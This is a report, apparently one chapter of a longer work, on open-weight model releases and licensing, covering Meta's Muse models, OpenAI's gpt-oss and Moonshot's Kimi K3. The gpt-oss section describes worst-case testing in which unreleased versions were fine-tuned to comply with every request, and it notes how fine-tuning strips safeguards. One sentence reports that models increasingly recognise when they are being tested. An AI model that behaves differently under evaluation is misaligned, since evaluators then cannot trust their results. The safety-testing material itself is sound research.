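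Meta gave up little by choosing such generous terms, because similar models were already free to download. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, Glimmer scored 76.0, Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.6 scored 77.2 and Google's Gemma 4 scored 66.6. If Meta had used a custom licence, developers who disliked it could have picked Qwen.

Zuckerberg published a long essay with the release. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world, ahead of those from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Nolan suspects that Meta also had a reason compatible with these public ones, which was that it needed to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. PPC Land noticed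 that the essay does not contain the word "advertising".

Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta had also promised to publish the weights for "a version of" Muse Spark 1.2. Meta did so on 15 October. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active for each token, that can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the model came from Muse Spark 1.2.

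The words "a version of" mattered because Meta had given the model extra safety training. People who download it run it without the filters on Meta's own services. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks the extra training lowered the model's score on a general index by about one point. Lambert ranks it well above any other American open-weight model but behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

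By then Meta had a better model, Muse Wonder, which it had launched three days earlier and is keeping closed. Wang said Meta would generally keep its most powerful models closed "because of both safety and capabilities" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). Only five weeks earlier, Constantin recalls, Zuckerberg had said it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them.

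Meta also went back to a custom licence. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, lists the main terms of the Muse Model License:

- developers may adapt the model and build it into their own software for free
- a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months
- products must show the label "Built with Muse Spark Open"
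- nobody may use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure

Lambert gives the revenue limit as $20 million a month rather than a year, which would make it twelve times as high. He adds that the terms cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on those outputs.

Constantin connects Meta's split between open and closed models with the EU's exemption for open-source AI, but Muse Spark Open would probably not qualify because its licence has a revenue limit. Competition is a simpler explanation for the two licences. Glimmer had close substitutes under permissive terms, whereas Muse Spark Open had no American equal, and the hosting companies most likely to want it were also the most able to pay.

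### Whether anyone owns a set of weights

Copyright would give Meta's terms much more force than a contract would. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, whereas a copyright owner can act against anyone who copies the work without permission, including people who never saw the terms.

No court has settled whether copyright covers weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) considers it unlikely, because copyright requires a human author and no human chooses the weights' values. The expense of training doesn't help a developer's claim, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1991, in a case about telephone directories, that hard work alone does not earn copyright. A developer could answer that its staff chose the data, architecture and settings, much as a photographer chooses the scene and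 exposure. But a photographer can roughly predict how the picture will look, while nobody on a training team could predict the value of a single weight.

Suppose that copyright does not protect the weights, and that company A accepts Meta's licence, downloads them and passes a copy to company B, which never agreed to the licence. Meta can sue A for breaking the contract but would have a weak claim against B. Mixpeek notes that the download page for Muse Spark Open is gated, so the first recipients have to accept the terms before they get the file. Meta's contract with those recipients is more likely to be enforceable than if it had only linked to its terms, since US courts tend to doubt that a link alone binds people. But the gate doesn't bind anyone who gets a copy from someone else. Trade secret law wouldn't help Meta against them either, because it stops protecting information once its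 owner has published it.

Software licences are a poor fit for weights even if copyright applies to them. Programmers broadly agree on what counts as a modified version of a program, but it is much less clear whether a fine-tuned model, a model's answers or a student model trained on those answers count as modified versions of the original weights. The student model is the hardest case for the owner because its file need not contain any of the original weights. A software licence also does not cover the rights of people whose work is in the training data, so a company that uses a model under the MIT licence could still face a claim from one of them.

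Permissive licences also conflict with bans on particular uses. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and lists every condition for redistributing the work. Chae and colleagues argue that this leaves no room for a separate policy that takes some of those rights back. Such a policy is probably closer to a request than a binding rule. Alibaba nevertheless publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, most of which it licenses under Apache 2.0, and Baseten, a hosting company, describes Muse Glimmer as subject to one too.

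### What happened when people broke the terms

After the 2023 leak, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of Llama, and Hugging Face did. Meta then sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, a copyright notice about a program that downloaded the leaked weights. GitHub took the program down the next day, but the copies on file-sharing networks remained. The removals don't show whether Meta had a valid copyright, because US law shields hosting sites from liability if they act on such notices promptly, and they usually comply without arguing. No court had to decide the question.

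Meta had even less control over how people used its models. Its policy for Llama banned military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's leading research academy, had built a military intelligence tool on a Llama model. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised, but could do little else. Within days, Meta gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama for national security.

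Companies did not always follow Meta's naming rules either. When DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama models on R1's answers in January 2025, it called the larger one DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, although Meta's licence required the name to begin with "Llama". The model stayed on Hugging Face under that name. Nvidia followed the rule, with names such as Llama-3.1-Nemotron. Lambert says that almost no one displays the required label, and he expects Meta to pursue only egregious breaches of the Muse licence.

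The revenue terms are much easier to enforce. A company that sells access to Muse Spark Open has to advertise, so Meta can find it, and a company with $20 million in revenue has money to lose and lawyers to check the licence. Meta's agreements with Llama's hosts suggest that such companies do pay. A licence on weights can bring in money from large, law-abiding businesses, but it gives almost no protection against an army or a criminal. A developer worried about misuse has to address it before publishing, by testing the model for safety or withholding the weights.

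### OpenMDW and the spread of permissive licences

In 2025 the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source software projects, introduced OpenMDW, a licence that avoids some of these problems. It covers all the "Model Materials" that a developer chooses to release, which can include the architecture, weights, data and documentation. The licence doesn't depend on an answer to the copyright question, because the developer gives permission under whatever copyright, patent, database or trade secret rights it may have. It places no restrictions on outputs, so people can use a model's answers to train another model.

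That is simpler for users, but it doesn't let a developer limit military use or charge hosting companies. It also can't grant rights that belong to others, such as the people who wrote the training text.

By August 2026, developers had used the licence for 48 models or groups of models, according to OpenMDW (2026), the project behind it. Nvidia accounted for 30 of the 48, so adoption still depended heavily on one company. Nvidia's own earlier licence also allowed commercial use, but it was a contract that people had to accept before using a model.

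Chae and colleagues counted the licences of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| Licence | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 307 | 61.4% |
| Custom, with restrictions on use | 89 | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma terms, with a separate use policy | 17 | 3.4% |
| Other, or none stated | 87 | 17.4% |

Apache 2.0 covered 223 of the 500 models, and MIT covered 63. Alibaba's Qwen family made up 96 of the 500, so much of the large share of permissive licences comes from one developer's choice. A count by downloads also favours small models, which more people can run, over the largest and most capable ones.

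The count predates the switch to Apache 2.0 by two major Western developers, Google and Meta, which *Latest open artifacts (#24)* reported in September (Brand and Lambert, 2026). In its earlier Gemma terms, Google had reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", which would be hard to do once the weights were on someone else's computer. The switch probably had more to do with Qwen, which competed for the same users without such conditions, than with this difficulty.

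At the same time, some leading Chinese developers were making their licenses stricter, with revenue-based terms like those of Kimi K3. Meta did the same with Muse Spark Open five weeks after Brand and Lambert's article. The strictness of a license in 2026 therefore depends less on the developer's country than on whether the model is a small one with many free substitutes or a large one that hosting companies will pay for.

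Nvidia is an exception, releasing even its largest Nemotron model on permissive terms. Models complement the chips it sells, so Nvidia still benefits from giving them away at a scale where Meta no longer relies on that strategy.

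## gpt-oss: how OpenAI decided to release weights

OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has more to lose by giving one away than Meta, which earns money from advertising, or Nvidia, which sells chips. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. With GPT-2, OpenAI had published the smaller versions first and watched how people used them. This time it released both models at once, after its researchers had tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could and measured the results.

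### What OpenAI released and what it kept

gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. OpenAI stored most of the weights in about 4 bits each instead of the usual 16, so the larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

OpenAI released the weights under Apache 2.0, with a separate usage policy. It also published the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, and code for running the models. It did not release the training data or the training code, and the fields for both are empty in the European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the pre-training data in a few sentences, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge. OpenAI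 disclosed little about post-training beyond saying that its techniques were similar to those used for o3, one of its leading closed models. Such limited disclosure is common. None of the sixteen notable open releases listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of the data that the Open Source AI Definition requires.

*OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thought OpenAI had deliberately built gpt-oss from publicly known components to avoid revealing anything about its best models. The model card supports this, since OpenAI cites published research for nearly every part of the design. The card also describes the mechanism that chooses which experts handle a token, although Goldman reported that OpenAI had withheld it. A simple layer scores all 128 experts, and the model uses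 the top four. DeepSeek had already published a similar design, so competitors learned very little from the architecture.

The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, about three-quarters of the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3. At $2.74 an hour, that comes to about $5.8 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model the result of "billions of dollars of research". Much of that research also served other models, but OpenAI had probably spent far more on finding good methods than on this one use of them. The release gave outsiders the model but not the methods. They can still learn something by distillation, because gpt-oss writes out its reasoning in full and the Apache 2.0 license lets anyone train another model on it.

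### Why OpenAI gave a model away

In January 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's R1, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. By the summer, Alibaba and Moonshot were also giving away strong reasoning models, and developers who wanted weights had little reason to consider OpenAI. Altman said he wanted the world to build on open AI made in the United States. Goldman also considers the release a response to competition and points out that OpenAI declined to compare gpt-oss with Chinese models on the usual tests of ability.

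Some organisations also can't use a hosted model because they aren't allowed to send their data to another company. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with early partners, including the telecoms company Orange, which were interested in running it on their own premises. Giving such organisations a free model costs OpenAI few sales. It may win some later, since gpt-oss works with the same programming interface as OpenAI's paid models. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) recommends those paid models to anyone who needs images, built-in tools or close integration with OpenAI's platform.

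OpenAI also limited competition with its own products by choosing how good a model to release. gpt-oss-120b performed almost as well as o4-mini, which OpenAI was then selling for less than o3, but not as well as o3 itself. OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days after it released gpt-oss.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Unlike ChatGPT, gpt-oss runs on other people's machines, so OpenAI can't withdraw it, monitor how people use it or stop them from training away its safeguards. After the release, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in gpt-oss. It could use the findings to improve later models, but it could not repair the copies that people had already downloaded.

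Because a release is permanent, the tests before it have to stay valid for much longer than the tests of a hosted service. A provider can test its hosted model again when someone invents a better agent harness, and can tighten its controls if the model turns out to be more capable than expected. A developer who publishes weights has to estimate what people will be able to do with them using tools that don't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues report that testing has also become less reliable, because models more often recognise that they are being tested. Uncertain evidence is therefore a reason to wait, since a developer who withholds weights can still release them later.

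Permanence also benefits legitimate users. A company that builds a product on gpt-oss knows that OpenAI can't withdraw the model or raise its price, and a scientist can repeat an experiment on the same weights years later.

### Testing the worst case

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that a determined attacker would modify the released version first. They tested unreleased versions of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had trained to comply with every request and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could not have built a comparable model from scratch.

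OpenAI used the results to assess whether the altered model reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

For the first question, OpenAI mostly used indirect tests, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure.

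| Biology test | Human score | Models tested, including o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in published procedures | 42% (median expert) | all lower |
| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (expert at the 80th percentile) | all lower |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | all higher |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% (expert at the 80th percentile), 80% (experts' consensus) | all between the two |

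The altered gpt-oss was about level with o3 on practical knowledge and behind it on the other tests. Since OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold, it reached the same judgement about gpt-oss. That conclusion therefore depends on the earlier decision about o3 being right. The threshold was also not far above these models, since in July OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product, as High in biology as a precaution.

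In cybersecurity, the altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles. Neither model could break into any of five simulated computer networks without hints. The extra training barely helped, apparently because most failures came from managing time poorly, misusing tools and stopping too early, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. The model had already been trained extensively in these general skills.

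The second question was harder to settle. When testing began, the best open-weight model was an updated R1. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than R1, by an average of about 3 to 5 points. Partway through the tests, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI ran its own comparison and found that on most biology tests at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss. It concluded that a release would not significantly advance the state of the art.

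That conclusion depended partly on what two competitors had done in the preceding weeks, and SecureBio had not tested either of their models. gpt-oss also beat all the open models by a clear margin on the unpublished procedures. But OpenAI had not given its competitors' models the same extra training or tools, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. Wallace and colleagues accept that gpt-oss may add a small amount of new biological capability, a more cautious answer than the plain "no" in the model card.

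### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the testing method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. In response to the review, OpenAI added the test on unpublished procedures and strengthened the simulated attack with more training data on finding mistakes in procedures.

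OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations from reviewers. The first was to use a stronger agent harness in all the tests. OpenAI had tried this in some of them and expected little further gain. The second was to drop the test on published procedures from the criteria for High because it covered the real risk imperfectly. OpenAI replied that it had no other test that measured the same thing. The third was to measure how far an open model could fill in answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI thought this would be uninformative because closed models seldom refused its test questions.

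The review improved the tests, but the reviewers did not independently repeat them. OpenAI also chose the reviewers and made the final decision.

### Marginal risk, and how small steps add up

OpenAI's second question concerns marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger that already exists. If an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding gpt-oss deprives other people of a useful tool without protecting anyone.

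However, each developer compares its model with a baseline that includes other developers' earlier releases. Suppose that a model becomes seriously dangerous at 100 points on some scale, the best open model scores 80, and developers regard an increase of 3 points as negligible. After seven releases that each add 3 points, the best open model scores 101, although every developer could truthfully say that its own release made little difference. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

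OpenAI's first question does this, because the High threshold stays the same when a competitor releases a better model. But the threshold binds only OpenAI. If another developer published a model above it, OpenAI would have to choose between keeping its limit, at a commercial cost and with little benefit to safety, and publishing a model above the threshold too. A shared limit would avoid that choice, which is one argument for proposals to make testing mandatory.

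Models with similar scores can also differ in marginal risk if one is easier to use. R1 has 671 billion weights and needs a server with several chips, while gpt-oss-120b runs on one chip. More people can therefore run and fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, including people who intend harm. Wallace and colleagues note that their comparison leaves out ease of use.

Closed models have since moved well past the level at which OpenAI judged gpt-oss safe to release. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, places OpenAI's closed Astra model at "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Mozilla cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. If the same gap applied to hacking, an open-weight model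 with Astra's abilities could appear early in 2027. The estimate measures general ability, though, so the gap in hacking may be longer or shorter.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Most safeguards are added in post-training, when the model already has the knowledge they are supposed to restrict. A developer who controls the training data can try to keep the model from learning it. Someone who wants the model to have that knowledge then has to teach it, not just remove a refusal.

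*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this idea. The researchers trained several models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens, using different filters on the data. The simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. A more selective version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a small trained classifier, which kept the harmless ones and reduced the share removed to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

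O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

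The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards could. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the post-training safeguards. This matters for open weights because many users fine-tune a model for innocent reasons and could disable a fragile safeguard by accident.

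Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models were trained on, and an attacker who can manage that much training can probably manage more. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing time. Even the fairly harmless dataset and test questions used in the study had cost more than $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it receives, for example through a web search. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this risk by adding a post-training safeguard, but no combination of defenses they tried resisted every attack. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. The experiment covered only one subject and used small models that were weaker than others of their size.

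OpenAI's results were less encouraging than those in *Deep Ignorance*. It had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved, they found no clear difference in biological ability. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the text on a subject is much milder than removing it, and OpenAI's models could search the web during some of the tests. But it does show that outsiders can learn little about how ignorant a model is from a developer's statement that it filtered the data.

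Outsiders could check such a statement more easily if the developer published the data, but publishing all of it can defeat the purpose of the filter. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, their code and the text they had trained on, but withheld the documents they had removed, because releasing those would make the unwanted material available in one place.

### Modules that a developer can delete

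Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate users need. A model that knows no virology is of little use to someone developing a vaccine. A developer could train one model with the knowledge and another without it, but each version needs its own training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get all the versions from one run. Most of them work at the research company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

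Their method adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. With four subjects, part of each layer computes

output = C(x) + m₁A₁(x) + m₂A₂(x) + m₃A₃(x) + m₄A₄(x)

where C is the shared core, A₁ to A₄ are the modules, and each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the training program reaches a text about virology, it always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. Knowledge of virology therefore collects mostly in its own module, which the developer can later delete.

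The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting modules from this model gave nearly the same results as training separate models on filtered data. For the five versions they compared, training separate models took five times as much computation. The four modules can be switched on and off in 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so the saving could be larger with more versions.

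Modular training did better than filtering when half of the training texts had no subject label. To compare the methods, Roland and colleagues worked out what fraction of an ordinary model's training would have given the same loss on the subjects they wanted to remove. The fraction was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, so the modular model kept less of the unwanted knowledge. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers into the general training text, but in a modular network most of what the model learns from them still seems to end up in the virology module. This helps in practice because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

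Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights and keep the complete model for approved users. They did not try this on a finished chatbot, and it isn't known whether post-training would spread the knowledge back into the shared weights. Their largest model had 5 billion weights. Their test of whether fine-tuning could restore the deleted knowledge used only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. Some subjects may also overlap too much to separate, since attacking a computer system requires much of the same knowledge as defending one.

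### Whether OpenAI has released newer weights

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, the same two models fine-tuned to check text against a written content policy. It does not appear to have published the weights of a more capable general-purpose model since gpt-oss. OpenAI lists nine releases between 9 July and 4 November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and several cheaper models, and none is open-weight. In August 2026 OpenAI still used gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of its new chip (*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*).

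## Kimi K3: revenue-based licences and the 2026 dispute over open weights

OpenAI risked little revenue by releasing gpt-oss, because it sold better models. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of its best model, Kimi K3. Moonshot also depends on selling access to its models, so the licence requires large hosting companies to reach an agreement with it. The release coincided with reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models, and American companies publicly disagreed about what the government should do.

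### A 1.56-terabyte download

Moonshot launched K3 through its apps and API on 16 July, and published the weights and a technical report on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download. K3 has about four times as many weights as DeepSeek-V3 and uses nearly three times as many per token.

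Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. The download is 1.56 terabytes, probably because Moonshot stores some parts at higher precision. Florian Brand, who works at Prime Intellect, says in Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap* that just loading the weights takes a whole machine of Nvidia B300 chips. Eight of these chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more chips with fast connections to run the model efficiently.

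Few customers would save money by renting that much hardware. At the $2.74 an hour that EconoTimes reported for an H100, 64 chips cost about $175 an hour, or $1.5 million a year. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so a company would have to generate about 11.7 million tokens an hour, day and night, before renting the chips became cheaper than buying the tokens. Counting Moonshot's smaller charge for input would lower that threshold, but using B300s, which cost more than H100s, would raise it. Analysts cited by Outlook Business also expect few users to run K3 themselves. Most people will get K3 from a hosting company, so a licence that restricts only hosts still covers most of the market.

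Moonshot's release did not include the training data. *Kimi K2* (2025) reported that K3's predecessor was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to Diogenes's notes on the K3 release, also titled *Kimi K3*, the model's 47-page report discusses its pre-training data and explains how training moved in four stages from inputs of 8,000 tokens to inputs of a million. The abstract of the report itself, *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes the model's efficiency partly to "refined training and data recipes". Outsiders can learn from such a description, but they can't search the training text as they can with Olmo.

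### Free code, restricted weights

Diogenes checked the download pages for each part of the release and found six engineering projects under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, while the weights have their own, stricter licence. One, *FlashKDA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), is a set of fast routines for K3's attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. Another, MoonEP, passes tokens between experts on different chips, and Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library* (2026) confirms its MIT licence. AgentENV runs the small virtual machines in which K3 practised its tasks. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot used 51 million of them. K3 wrote two of the six projects as demonstrations.

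Moonshot AI, however, also puts the code in the model's own repository under the same strict licence as the weights. This code consists of five Python files that handle settings, text and images. They total about 62 kilobytes, and the whole package is 25 million times as large. Moonshot can hardly have written a special licence to protect those files, so the restrictions must be there for the weights.

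Moonshot could have restricted all its code or given everything away, but it attached commercial conditions only to the model. This is direct evidence that one company thinks the commercial value lies there. An outside programmer has already rewritten K3's architecture and training procedure from the report. The result, also called *Kimi K3*, runs a version with 20 million weights on a laptop but leaves out training at full scale, so the design is available to anyone but produces only a toy model without Moonshot's weights.

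The licences are also consistent with the free code being valuable. Moonshot says K3's architecture and its training and data recipes together made training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If that is right, a rival that adopted all of them could get the same results with 40% of the compute, which would save $600 million on a $1 billion budget. Moonshot gives away MoonEP, which contributed to this gain, according to Open Source For You.

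A better explanation is that Moonshot can collect money for its weights but not for its methods. A hosting company has to advertise K3 by name, whereas a rival laboratory that borrowed a chip-scheduling method would have no reason to tell anyone. Free engineering code also makes K3 cheaper to run, so hosts can sell more of it, and Moonshot wants a share of those sales. The strict licence therefore shows where Moonshot expects revenue, but not how much a competitor could learn from the code and methods.

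### Who needs Moonshot's permission

K2's licence was the MIT licence with one extra paragraph, which required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2". For K3, Moonshot added a clause about companies that run a "Model as a Service" business. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have had combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months (both provisions are quoted in Willison, 2026).

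The limit counts all of a company's revenue, not just its sales of K3, so Amazon would need an agreement before selling any access to the model. Interconnected, a publication on technology and US–China relations, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. Most other companies can use K3 internally for free, but a host above the limit needs the agreement before using K3 for "any commercial purpose", which seems to include its own internal work.

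Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source". The hosting clause would keep K3 from meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition, and probably from qualifying for the EU's exemption too.

Two other leading Chinese developers also make some companies ask permission, as Brand and Lambert found when they compared licences in September.

| Model | Who is affected | What they must do |
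|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | hosts with total revenue above $20 million over 12 months | sign an agreement with Moonshot |
| GLM-5.3 | hosts with total revenue above $10 billion over 12 months | pass a security review by Z.ai |
| MiniMax M3 | companies above a revenue threshold | sign an agreement with MiniMax |

Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) used the MIT licence for its models up to GLM-5.2. The threshold in its new licence is so high that it affects only a few very large companies, which must undergo a review but don't have to pay. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that the clause applies to services that give customers meaningful control over the model's inputs, settings or training data, and excludes some products for end users. Brand and Lambert's main complaint is that the licence doesn't define "affiliates", so a small host partly owned by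 a very large company can't be sure whether the clause applies to it. Z.ai kept the MIT licence for a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, much as Meta used Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer but not for Muse Spark Open.

The trend is less uniform than the table suggests. MiniMax also bans certain uses of M3, but users had complained about the previous version's terms, and many welcomed the new terms as an improvement. Alibaba released the largest Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion weights, under a custom licence. This looks strict compared with the Apache 2.0 licence on most of its smaller models, but Alibaba had generally kept its biggest models closed, so even a custom licence gives outsiders more than they had before.

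### How hosting revenue pays for free weights

Moonshot's first model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. Publication made Moonshot well known in the United States, where almost nobody had previously heard of it. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, used a Kimi model to help build its own agent, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work, as Fortune (2026) reports. But other companies could also host those models and keep all the revenue, because K2's licence required only a label.

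Moonshot has been seeking up to 30% of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's K3-related revenue, according to a Reuters report described in Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. The talks were at an early stage and had produced no agreement. Outlook Business reports that Moonshot has signed similar deals with smaller platforms, and that Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, has confirmed one.

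If a host charged $15 for a million output tokens, a 30% share would give Moonshot $4.50 and leave the host $10.50 for chips and profit. A host of an MIT-licensed model can undercut the developer because it doesn't have to recover the cost of training, but a host that pays Moonshot has less room to cut its price. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, seven companies were already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot.

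By a rough calculation, hosts would need to sell about $61 million worth of K3 for a 30% share to cover the cost of pre-training it. If K3 had trained on as many tokens as K2, its pre-training would have taken 6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24, operations. That is 6.7 million H100-hours at the speed assumed for the 7-billion-weight example, or about $18 million at $2.74 an hour. The true figures are certainly higher, because the calculation covers only one pre-training run, and K3 may have trained on more text.

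Moonshot's annual recurring revenue exceeded $200 million by the time K3 appeared, but the company had also raised $2 billion from investors in May, according to Fortune. Investors are therefore still paying for much of the work, and they hope to be repaid from the revenue from hosting and Moonshot's own services.

Besides paying Moonshot, hosts can help it reach more users. Moonshot doesn't have enough chips to meet demand and had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time after the launch. An American host can supply the chips and also serve customers who refuse to send their data to a company in China.

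Competition limits what Moonshot can charge. Fortune puts the price of a million output tokens at $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, while Anthropic's Claude Fable costs $50. Customers pay $15 for K3 only while it is clearly better than the cheaper models. If someone releases an equally good model under the MIT licence, the hosts will have little reason to keep paying Moonshot.

### How far K3 was behind closed models

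Moonshot AI accepts that K3 trailed the two best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table combines Artificial Analysis's overall index, as codepointer reports it, with some results from Moonshot's comparison.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 57.1 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 51.1 |
| Difficult questions in many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam, without tools) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | – |
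| Programming (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
| Very long programming tasks (SWE-Marathon) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | – |

K3 scored much closer to the closed models on the index than to GLM-5.2, the next-best open-weight model. It also led on very long programming tasks, but Fable 5 hit a fallback on 35% of them, which may have lowered Fable 5's score. On DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own agent harness and 67.3 with another, so on that test, at least, its score came from the weights.

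It is harder to convert such scores into how many months open models are behind closed ones. Brand complains that after every open release, one side picks tests that show the new model level with the best closed ones, and the other picks tests that show it a year behind. In Brand's own programming work, K3 was about as good as GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Its code was simpler and easier to read, but it missed rare cases that OpenAI's models caught.

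Users also wait longer than the release date suggests. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models with Brand, thought people might need an extra month before they could fine-tune K3 and run it at scale, because it was much larger than earlier open models. Brand was more optimistic, because hosts now often receive the weights before release.

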